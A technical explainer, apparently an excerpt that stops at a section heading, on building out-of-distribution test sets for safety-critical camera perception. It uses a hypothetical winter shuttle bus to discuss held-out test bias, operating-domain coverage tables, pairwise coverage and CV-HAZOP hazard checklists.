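# Out-of-distribution test sets for safety-critical machine perception, built from situations that experts foresee

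## Why a held-out test set does not show how a perception system copes with change

Machine perception uses software to turn sensor signals, most often camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian on the left and a lorry ahead. Driver-assistance systems, robots, drones and aircraft warning systems depend on it, and in many of them a missed object can get someone hurt. Nobody has managed to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and coat, so developers fit a deep neural network (a large mathematical function built in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers) to labelled example images. They then count its errors on other images that they kept back. An out-of-distribution test set adds labelled images of conditions that the original recordings lack, such as snow when all the recordings show dry streets.

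In an invented example, a driverless, low-speed shuttle bus has a forward-facing camera, and a neural network searches ten images a second for pedestrians. Its developers recorded all the training images on dry days in one city. An operator wants to run the shuttle all year in a northern port city, with snow, sea fog, long winter nights and dock workers in survival suits. The network does very well on images held out from the original recordings, and the operator would like to know how well that score predicts its performance in January.

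### What a held-out score measures

The shuttle's network takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers until its boxes closely match those that people drew by hand. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car-parts maker Bosch stress that a network trained this way learns only correlations between pixels and boxes, not semantic or causal relationships. If dark legs on pale asphalt happen to predict a pedestrian well in the training city, the network may come to depend on them, and nothing in the training will discourage this.

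The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training data came, and how often each occurs. For the shuttle, it is dry daytime streets in one city, many with people in light clothes, a few with umbrellas, and none with snow. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. A held-out test set, which is data that developers keep out of training, normally comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same gaps.

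Why this matters is easiest to see in the definition of a failure probability that Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses for aircraft systems:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the possible images, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets image $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that the image occurs. A network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and the only randomness is in which images arrive. Moving the shuttle north changes the probabilities $\Pr(x)$ but not the values of $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$.

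Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of dry images and 20% of snowy ones, and the held-out set contains only dry images. The measured error rate is then about 1%. In a month when a quarter of the images show snow and the rest are dry, the overall error rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%, or 5.75%. A held-out set of ten times as many dry images would give a more precise estimate of the 1%, but still no information about the error rate on snowy images.

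Even for the training city, the test score tends to overstate performance. Willers and colleagues point out that consecutive video frames are nearly alike, that recording cars pass the same places repeatedly, and that developers who keep consulting a test set end up optimising for it. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the effect of repeated places. In NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test places no longer overlap, then compared planners trained on the old and new splits on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either planner had trained on. The three sensor-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale when their training data included no drives through the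 test places. A planner with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one of these planners, on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. But when Poh and colleagues repeated the test on recorded scenes with two other planners, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The effect under re-rendering is unsettled, but the second result is more relevant here because a held-out test set also consists of ordinary recordings.

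### A new look and new content

The shuttle will face two kinds of change. In a shift of appearance, the objects stay the same but look different. A pedestrian in falling snow is still a pedestrian, and the correct bounding box has not moved. This is called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs while the rule that links inputs to labels stays fixed. In a shift of content, objects appear that were not in the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. For the shuttle, it might be a mooring bollard that the network mistakes for a person.

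The dock worker in a survival suit is hard to place in either category. Ferreira and colleagues classify winter clothing as "semantic shift" and call unknown classes "novelty", while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* and other papers use "semantic shift" for unknown classes. Anyone comparing papers has to check which meaning is intended. When building a test set, developers can use software to simulate a change of weather in an existing photograph and keep its label, but a new kind of object requires new material and sometimes a decision about which label is right.

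Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, ran an experiment close to the shuttle's situation. They trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes alone and tested them, without any adjustment, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detector with the best clear-weather score was YOLO11m. Its average precision for people (a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes) was as follows:

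| Condition | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.64 |
| Snow | 0.58 |
| Fog | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.49 |
| Night | 0.42 |

It found 36% of the labelled people at night, compared with 55% on clear days. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with weather, because the clear scenes came from one dataset and the others from a second, with different streets and cameras. The experiment included no clear-weather images from the second dataset, so it could not separate the effect of snow from the effect of these differences.

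A buyer may not even be able to choose the right detector from a held-out score. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), three detectors had to meet the same requirement under graded fog and low light. At one combination of the two, the detector with the highest clean score was the only one that failed. It still met the requirement most often overall, at 3,007 of 4,201 combinations, so the clean score was a fair guide on the whole. But a buyer who relied on that score would choose the wrong detector for the port's winter evenings if they had that one combination of fog and low light.

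### Measuring, detecting, adapting, attacking

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a paper on certifying AI for critical systems, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University distinguishes several lines of research on unfamiliar inputs. Measuring OOD performance means testing the network on labelled images from unfamiliar conditions and counting its errors. Only this method produces the number that the shuttle's operator needs. OOD detection adds a monitor that flags inputs that look unfamiliar, but it does not show how the network will behave on them. Domain adaptation changes the network so that it works better on a new kind of data, such as images of real roads after training on video-game footage, but it does not measure how well the network performs.

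Research on adversarial attacks concerns inputs deliberately altered to cause an error. Lohn treats such attacks as partly separate from certification and compares them to draining a car's brake fluid, which is easy to do but does not lead people to call cars brittle. Attackers also adapt to new defences, unlike natural hazards such as snow.

Existing monitors cannot replace measuring a system's accuracy on unfamiliar images. To make that accuracy hardly matter, a monitor would have to recognise every such image so that the system could stop or hand over control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that many monitors instead check whether an input produces unusual internal signals or low confidence in the network, and an input from a different distribution need not produce either. Ferreira and colleagues add that some OOD inputs are harmless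 and some familiar ones are dangerous, and would rather judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), detection research also deals mostly with new object classes, whereas much of the change the shuttle faces in a northern winter is in appearance.

Even with a perfect monitor, the system needs a safe way to respond when an input is flagged. Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger when the input is unfamiliar. It has to swerve or hold its course, and safety then depends on how well its perception works on that input. A low-speed shuttle can usually brake to a halt instead. But a monitor that flags every snowy image would keep the shuttle out of service for the winter, and stopping on a level crossing is not safe.

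### The reliability that safety standards expect

How good would the shuttle's perception have to be? Safety engineers express such demands as safety integrity levels, which the international standard IEC 61508 defines for electronic systems of all kinds. A level sets a target for the probability that a safety function fails dangerously. The standard has one scale for functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the maximum rates:

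| Level | On demand: failures per use | Continuous: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Lohn gives approximate figures for the separate failure-rate scales used for cars and aircraft. The car industry's scale starts at one failure per million hours, and aviation's runs from one per thousand hours for minor functions to one per billion hours for the most critical.

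Lohn then applied the most lenient of these aviation targets, one failure in a thousand hours, to a network that processes ten images a second. At 36,000 images an hour, the network can make only one error in 36 million images, which requires an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter, at one error in 36 billion images.

For comparison, Lohn used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories that has long been the standard test for image classifiers. In 2020 the best classifiers had an accuracy in the upper 80s of percent on the first guess and in the upper 90s within five guesses. The first-guess record has risen only a little since then. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 test photographs and found about 12% of the old labels wrong. The best classifier in their comparison,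 EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new. It reached 96.9% on photographs with a single labelled category where old and new labels agree, which are probably the easier ones. GPT-5.4, a general model for text and images, scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that such models' scores also depend heavily on how the test poses the question.

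Even the highest accuracy figure, 96.9%, means about 1,100 wrong answers an hour at ten images a second, an error rate roughly a million times too high for aviation's most lenient level. That figure also measures accuracy only on familiar material. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports that the DINOv3-B network drops from 83.6% to 74.9% on ImageNetV2, a newly gathered set of photographs in the same categories. Faulty labels may explain part of that drop, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNetV2 has a higher share of them than their relabelled version of the original set.

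Lohn's calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every image the network gets wrong as a failure of the whole system. Willers and colleagues point out that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour has done no harm yet if it misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Systems also combine results from several images. In the aircraft braking system that Pai analyses, the software looks for a "No Entry" sign in twelve successive images and confirms it after a set number of detections. If the shuttle worked similarly and needed only one detection in twelve images, a network that missed a pedestrian in half of all images would miss the pedestrian in all twelve only once in 4,096 times, provided the misses were independent.

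The failures are unlikely to be independent. Twelve successive images of a worker in a pale suit against a snowbank are almost the same image, and a deterministic network that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. The chance of missing the worker altogether is then much closer to one half than to the one in 4,096 that independent failures would give. Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently, but adding a second sensor may not achieve this, because fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner together. Combining images or sensors can therefore make up for a mediocre network in ordinary conditions, but it helps least in unfamiliar ones.

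The standards also do not set a pass mark for a neural network. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and prescribe rigour in development instead, and Lohn offers the rates only as a rough guide to the size of the problem. Voting on the third edition of the first part of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. IEC (2026) describes a scope that now addresses artificial intelligence, largely by reference to outside guidance.

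### The steps of the procedure

The obvious repair would be to add some snow scenes to the held-out set. Willers and colleagues warn against it, since a score estimates average performance only if its images occur in the same proportions as in service, and hand-picked rare scenes upset those proportions. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that hand-collected image sets can ever yield a trustworthy average. A hospital that keeps every X-ray from one year comes close to a random sample of its own work, and the shuttle's operator could likewise send a camera round the port for a year, but even that would catch few of the rare situations. A separate OOD test set, with its own score for each situation, avoids the mixing. For the shuttle, the work runs as follows:

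1. Compare the training data with the written conditions of service, and note what is missing.
2. Have experts list the situations that could degrade perception, and check how much the list misses.
3. Write down what counts as an example of each situation and how far it lies from the training data, then gather and label enough real images.
4. Restyle existing labelled images to imitate further changes of appearance.
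5. Run the network on both kinds of image, and check whether the restyled ones predict its failures on real ones.
6. Weigh the error rate in each situation by how often the shuttle will meet it, and decide whether and where it may run.

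## Finding out what the training data leaves out

Experts can name what the training data lack only after someone has worked out what the data contain. The shuttle's developers know that they recorded on dry days, but they may not know how often the sun was low, whether puddles remained from the night before, or how dirty the lens was. They need to list the conditions the shuttle will meet, in enough detail to tell which images show each one, and then count those images.

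### Writing the operating domain as attributes and values

The operating domain is a written description of the conditions in which the system has to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats it as a set of attributes, each with a data type such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Each situation then has one value for each attribute.

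Developers can start from a published list of attributes. For automated vehicles the usual one is the standard ISO 34503, in which ISO (2023) sorts them under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as junctions, road surfaces and bridges. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard grew out of a free British specification by Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which suggests concrete values:

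| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain, mm per hour | light (under 2.5), moderate (to 7.6), heavy (to 50), violent (to 100), cloudburst |
| Snowfall, by visibility | light (over 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Ambient light | day (over 2,000 lux), low light, night (under 1 lux) |
| Airborne particles | marine, mist or fog, sand and dust, smoke, volcanic ash |
| Road surface condition | icy, flooded, mirage, snow, standing water, wet, contaminated |

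The British document now has a different job: BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

Khastgir's worked example, which is similar to the shuttle, describes an off-road trial in a London park, in space shared with pedestrians, with wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 mm an hour, and light or moderate snow. The rain limit falls inside the "heavy" band, so a team that recorded only the band could not tell which of its heavy-rain images lay within the domain.

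Road users' clothing and the state of the sensor both affect camera images, but they are easy to leave out. The British list divides road users by type and has no entry for clothing, so the shuttle's developers would have to add the survival suits, which the specification allows. The main ISO taxonomy omits the state of the sensor because it leaves aspects internal to the vehicle to an annex. Willers and colleagues recommend listing the camera's mounting tolerances and ageing.

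ISO also distinguishes the design domain, the conditions the developers built the system for, from the target domain, the real conditions in which it will be deployed. It acknowledges that no practical definition of the design domain will cover everything in the target domain. The shuttle's training data should therefore be checked against the conditions at the port, including any that the original design never mentioned.

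A machine-readable definition makes the comparison easier to repeat. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into a template that rejects values outside a permitted range, such as a lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The industry association ASAM (2025) has published OpenODD, a common exchange format. In any format, readers need to know how to treat an attribute that the definition does not mention. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, which includes only what it lists. A permissive definition includes everything it does not rule out, so the shuttle's domain would include freezing spray unless someone had excluded it.

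### Counting images against the list

ISO requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the operating domain. Willers and colleagues want developers to make the same comparison for the data, by verifying that each specified variation occurs and measuring how often.

Metadata are the easiest place to start. Each recording has a time and a position, from which a short script can calculate the sun's height, and a weather archive supplies rain and temperature. Counting the boxes that people drew for training gives the number of pedestrians and lorries. But the weather data come from a station somewhere else, and Khastgir notes that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so an hourly reading from the airport may put "light rain" on images of a dry street. Logs also don't record details such as a survival suit or a film of salt on the lens.

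For those, developers can run a second network that tags each image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result depends on that network's settings. The researchers set out to separate photographs from renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics) in LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand, trained taggers on 13,000 and kept the rest for checking. At the default threshold, the taggers classed 13.9% of the collection as renditions. When the researchers set the threshold so that 98% of tags were right, that share fell to 7.9%, and the share classed as "ambiguous" grew from 25% to 64%. At that setting, the photograph tagger found only 44% of the photographs in the test sample.

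A strict tagger threshold works well for showing that a condition is present in the training data, but anyone trying to show that it is absent should set a loose threshold and check the hits by hand. With a strict threshold, the tagger may find no images of the condition simply because it missed them.

Taggers also tend to fail on the images that matter most here. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models that handle text and images questions such as "Does this image contain a bicycle?", using everyday photographs and two collections of street scenes. Several of the models found about 90% of the objects on ordinary items, but 26 to 43 percentage points fewer on hard items, which two other networks had both matched poorly with the object's name. The models date from around 2024 and newer ones may do better, but if a tagger misses a half-hidden worker in odd clothing, the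 data will appear to contain no such worker.

Similarity search needs no tags. An encoder, usually part of a large pretrained network, turns each image $I$ into a list of numbers $f(I)$, its feature vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s(I,J)=\frac{f(I)\cdot f(J)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert f(J)\rVert}$$

The developers can take a photograph of a dock worker in a survival suit and look at the twenty training images with the highest similarity scores. If all twenty show people in raincoats, the training data probably contains no survival suits. But the scores depend on the encoder, and the closest match to a snowy street may be the same street in summer.

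Searching a dataset for images similar to particular pictures can also miss most of the category those pictures belong to. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an earlier study from the same group, removed from LAION the images most similar to several test sets, two of which consist largely of renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their taggers over the remaining images, they found that at least 6.4%, more than 11 million, were renditions, because the search had found those that closely resembled the test images and missed most of the others.

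Developers who already have some footage from the port can find the nearest training image to each port image, then look first at the port images whose nearest neighbour is furthest away. Nobody has to think of the survival suit beforehand. Willers and colleagues propose a related step after the written list, since a list in words can miss biases in the pixels. They suggest using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, then sampling the compressed space for data points that the first step missed. These methods find gaps without describing them, so someone still has to work out what the images around each gap have in common.

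### Absent values, rare values and absent combinations

Suppose the developers made forty drives on clear days, and on hearing about the port added two more, one on a clear night under street lamps and one by day in falling snow. A coverage table for light and weather, counted in drives, looks like this:

| | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dusk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
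| Night, street lamps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night, unlit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows or columns for rain, fog, dusk and unlit night contain only zeros, so these conditions are absent from the training data. Snow is present but rare. An hour of recording in snow yields thousands of images, but they all show one snowfall and perhaps a few dozen people, so it is safer to count separate drives or days than images.

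There is no general threshold below which a value counts as rare, but it is sensible to compare its frequency in the training data with its frequency in service. Snow appears in only one of the 42 drives in this training data, but it might appear in a quarter of the images from a northern January. Rare values belong on the experts' list along with absent ones, because the network has little chance of learning from one drive what people in snow have in common.

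Snow at night is also missing, but the totals don't show this because the snow column and the lamp-lit row each contain a drive. Such gaps matter, as the earlier experiment with mixtures of fog and low light showed. Khastgir tells developers to consider weather attributes together, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a nested list of conditions for a small robot vehicle, with light, medium and heavy grades. In their first pass, they added only one condition at a time to the ordinary scene. This makes the cause of a failure easy to identify but cannot expose a failure that needs two conditions at once.

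### Pairwise coverage

Checking every full combination soon becomes impossible. Take five attributes for the shuttle, with four values each:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Road surface | dry, wet, snow-covered, icy |
| Clothing | pale, dark, high-visibility, survival suit |
| Lens | clean, wet, salt-coated, partly iced |

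Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of each attribute occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. The five attributes form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover.

We assume that people in the 42 drives wore both pale and dark clothes on the forty clear days, but only dark clothes on the two extra drives. We also assume that the lens was clean and the roads were dry on every drive except the snowy one, when the lens was wet and snow covered the roads. The data then include 10 of the 20 values, but only 27 of the 160 pairs and 4 of the 1,024 full combinations. Of the 133 missing pairs, 13 join two values that each appear in the data, such as snow at night, or a pale coat on a snow-covered road, where a camera has little contrast.

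The same arithmetic helps in planning new recordings. Each scene has one value for each of the five attributes and therefore covers ten pairs, so covering all 160 pairs takes at least 16 scenes. A known arrangement, called an orthogonal array, achieves this minimum for five attributes with four values each. Some pairs may be impossible, such as steady rain on a dry road. The developers can replace the scene with that pair with two scenes, one with rain on a wet road and one with clear weather on a dry road, and keep the other three values in both. The resulting 17 scenes cover the remaining 159 pairs.

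Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three conditions together. Five attributes with four values each have 640 triples, and the 16 scenes contain only 160 of them. A worker in a survival suit, in fog, on an unlit quay may not be among them. If experts think a particular triple is dangerous, they should add it explicitly. The method also treats all pairs as equally important, and it ensures only that each pair occurs, which doesn't provide nearly enough images to estimate an error rate.

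### When the network has also learned from the web

All this assumes that the developers have all the training data. Many perception networks start from a general image network that someone else trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, and the developers only adjust it with their own recordings. In that case, the shuttle's network may have learned from pictures of snow, fog and survival suits before its developers recorded anything.

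Web pretraining has made some standard robustness tests less informative. ImageNet-C, published in 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage to ImageNet's photographs, which was a reasonable test when networks trained only on clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION-400M web collection for these distortions by name and easily found similar images. They then designed six distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, producing about 131,000 images. By a standard measure of distance in feature space, the new set is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The scores of 58 models had levelled off on a 16-category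 version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new set.

Low scores could mean that the distortions destroy the information a model needs. To check, Li and colleagues trained one large model further on distorted images. Its accuracy on the bent lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so most of that information had survived. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. Such a test is of limited use for the shuttle, since the port will never look like a mosaic. It measures how well a network handles strange images in general, but the operator needs to know how well the shuttle's network works in snow.

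Finding similar images in the web data does not prove that they caused the good scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removal. They trained the same network, a version of CLIP (which learns to match pictures with captions), from scratch on equally large sets of 57 million images, and tested it on photographs and renditions that they had sorted with their taggers:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
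|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When renditions such as drawings were removed from the training data, the network lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The earlier study had removed only the training images most similar to the test images, and the relative loss was 4.8% on one set of renditions and 10.8% on another. Accuracy on renditions therefore depended mostly on whether the training data included any. The researchers expect the same for other kinds of change but left that test to later work. If they are right, a web-pretrained detector that does well in snow probably does so largely because its training data included snowy pictures.

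Even when the training data includes a situation, a network may not handle it well. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found the most similar LAION image for each image in five test collections, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. A better predictor was how closely the pretrained network matched the image with its correct label before any further training. One of the best methods, CLIPood, scored 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones. Part of that gap is unrelated to pretraining, because even a model trained on images from the target collections fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. Poorly matched objects also tended to be small in the picture, which makes them hard for any network to recognise.

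Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data, so Lin and colleagues use the model's behaviour as evidence. Most models in their comparison were 20 to 30% less accurate on the hard items than on ordinary ones, and the closed models' drops in accuracy fell within the range of the open models'. They take this as a sign that the items are out-of-distribution for both kinds of model. The inference is weak because the items had been chosen, using two networks, for being hard to match, and hard items lower the scores of most models whether or not similar images were in the training data.

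"Absent from the training data" can therefore mean several things, and developers should state in a coverage table which one applies. They can confirm that snow at night is absent from their own recordings by counting. They can check the pretraining data only if those data are open to search, and the check is limited by the accuracy of the tagger or encoder. For a closed model, they can measure how badly the network handles labelled images of snow at night, but this shows only that a weakness exists, not what caused it.

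The shuttle's operator needs to know the error rate in snow in any of these cases, so doubt about the pretraining data is no reason to drop snow from the test set. But if the network was trained on a million snowy pictures from the web, a high score in snow suggests only that it handles snow well. The score is poor evidence that the network will handle conditions missing from its training data.

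## Listing untested situations with guide words

A coverage table shows gaps only in the conditions that someone thought to include. If none of the shuttle's developers has stood on a quay in January, their table will have no row for the floodlights on the cranes, and counting images will not add one. The chemical industry has long addressed this problem with the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Experts divide a plant into parts on paper, pick a parameter such as the flow through a pipe, and combine it with short prompts called guide words. For each combination, such as "no flow", "more flow" or "reverse flow", they ask what it would mean and what would follow from it. Many of the answers are uninteresting, but the procedure makes the experts consider cases such as reverse flow.

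In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision in general. They also considered two other standard methods: failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works back to its causes. They chose HAZOP because it works for systems that engineers know little about at the start, and because the other methods have no equivalent of the guide words to prompt ideas.

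### From the lamp to the algorithm

A HAZOP needs a model of the system, and this one traces how information about a scene reaches the algorithm. Light carries everything a camera can register about the scene. It leaves a source, crosses a medium (usually air, with whatever is floating in it), bounces off one or more objects and enters the camera, which turns it into numbers for the algorithm. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and a hazard is anything that causes this. The experts assign each hazard to the place where the loss or distortion first occurs. For example, they assign salt on the shuttle's lens to the camera, although the symptom is a missing box in the algorithm's output.

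The model has seven parts, which HAZOP calls locations: light sources, medium, single object, several objects together, camera optics and mechanics, camera electronics, and algorithm. Objects appear twice because some problems, such as one object hiding another, arise only between them. Each location has parameters that describe its state. Those of the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters in all, and the experts combined each one with these guide words:

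| Group | Guide words |
|---|---|
| Basic | no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than |
| Space | where else, spatial periodic, spatial aperiodic, close / remote, in front of / behind |
| Time | early / late, before / after, faster / slower, temporal periodic, temporal aperiodic |

The basic guide words are part of every HAZOP, and the researchers adapted or added the others for images. If each pair counts as one, there are 17 guide words, which gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations.

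For each combination, the experts wrote down a meaning, a consequence and a hazard. Applied to the particles in the medium, "more" means more particles than expected. They scatter light and reduce visibility, so the algorithm recognises objects less well. "Close" means a particle right in front of the camera, which can hide an object or look like one. A weather table with a single column for snow would merge these two cases, although the first produces a grey veil and the second a large white blob. Some combinations lead to hazards that few people would name unprompted. For example, "more" applied to transparency means air that is clearer than expected, with more contrast than the algorithm was built for.

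Several contributors worked through the combinations separately, then compared and discussed their answers, with at least three authors covering each location. This took a year, and Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in a short *ERCIM News* article that nine experts took part. The final list has 947 entries, which is more than the number of combinations because some combinations have several meanings. Others have none. For example, "close" and "remote" mean nothing when applied to camera electronics.

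The published list, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, is rough. Many rows only refer to another row ("See Less"), a few are marked "MISSING", and one lists relativistic effects as a consequence of a lamp moving faster than expected. The list is a good source of ideas, but it would need editing before a camera crew could work from it.

### Cutting the list down to one task

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, in which an algorithm matches points between the images of two cameras and calculates distance from their displacement, called disparity. Six vision experts, some of them new to the method, reviewed all 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and found 106 that nobody could check from the images alone, which left 289. They made about a fifth of the wordings more specific and then looked for at least one example of each hazard in three public datasets. The Middlebury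 sets show indoor scenes and KITTI shows streets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Different hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 |

Even KITTI contains only 76 of the 289 hazards (26%). Most of the hazards found in the datasets involve too much light, too little light, blank surfaces or hidden objects. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources together were missing from all three datasets, and many of these will occur in a northern port in winter.

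The researchers then checked whether the marked places were difficult. They ran six stereo algorithms on three datasets and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no value. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the marked areas than in whole images. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, with a median of about 1.6.

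A small patch might have a higher error rate than a whole image for reasons that have nothing to do with the hazard. To rule this out, the researchers measured the error inside four different masks:

- the outline that the expert had drawn around the hazard
- a box of the same size, centred on the same point
- a box of the same size in a random place
- the whole image, apart from a strip on the left

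The random boxes gave about the same error as whole images, so patch size was not the cause. The centred boxes came close to the outlines, although the outlines were usually somewhat worse. Anyone marking hazards can therefore often draw a box instead of an outline, which is much quicker.

The KITTI ratios are the least reliable. The correct distances in that dataset come from a laser scanner, which also fails on reflections, glass and very dark surfaces. As a result, it provides values for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines, compared with 46% of all pixels, and some of the worst errors probably went uncounted.

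More importantly, nobody gave the same images to experts without the list. Someone who works on stereo vision could probably identify a blank wall as a problem without guide words. The experiment shows that the experts marked places that are hard for the algorithms, but not whether the guide words led them to more such places than brainstorming would have. The result is also specific to stereo matching. A blank wall is hard to match between two images but should cause few problems for a pedestrian detector, so the shuttle's team can reuse the general list but has to make its own selection.

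### One agreed wording for each entry

The entry "Medium is optically thicker than expected" could describe fog, smoke or muddy water. Analysts who applied the general list to a dataset interpreted such entries quite differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote a list specific to stereo vision. They left out most hazards that involve time, started with about 750 general entries, quickly discarded those unrelated to stereo and discussed the remaining 350. After merging duplicates, they had 117 entries, each with one agreed sentence about what an image must show. The entry about the thicker medium, for example, became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

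At least two people then examined each of the selected datasets, which included KITTI, the Middlebury sets and frames from an animated film. They found 48 of the 117 hazards in at least one dataset and 50 in none. They set other entries aside because reference values were missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed. One of the 50 missing hazards is dried mud on the lens, which blurs part of the image, much as salt spray will on the shuttle.

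Zendel and colleagues sorted the missing situations into two groups. A border case is difficult, but the system should still produce a meaningful result. In a negative test case, the system is expected to fail, and the test checks whether it does so in a defined way, for instance by marking part of its output as invalid. For the shuttle, a thin film of salt on the lens would be a border case. A lens covered in ice would be a negative test case, and the correct output would be a fault signal. The list should state which kind each entry is. Otherwise the team may count a correct fault signal as a missed pedestrian.

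Frames with a marked hazard were more common among the difficult frames, for every algorithm and in every dataset. The analysts preferred frames that showed a hazard at its strongest, which weakens this evidence. More usefully, 13 hazard frames from the animated film separated the good algorithms from the bad about as well as 13 random frames did. Unlike random frames, the hazard frames also come with a suggested reason for each failure.

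### Adding a laser scanner

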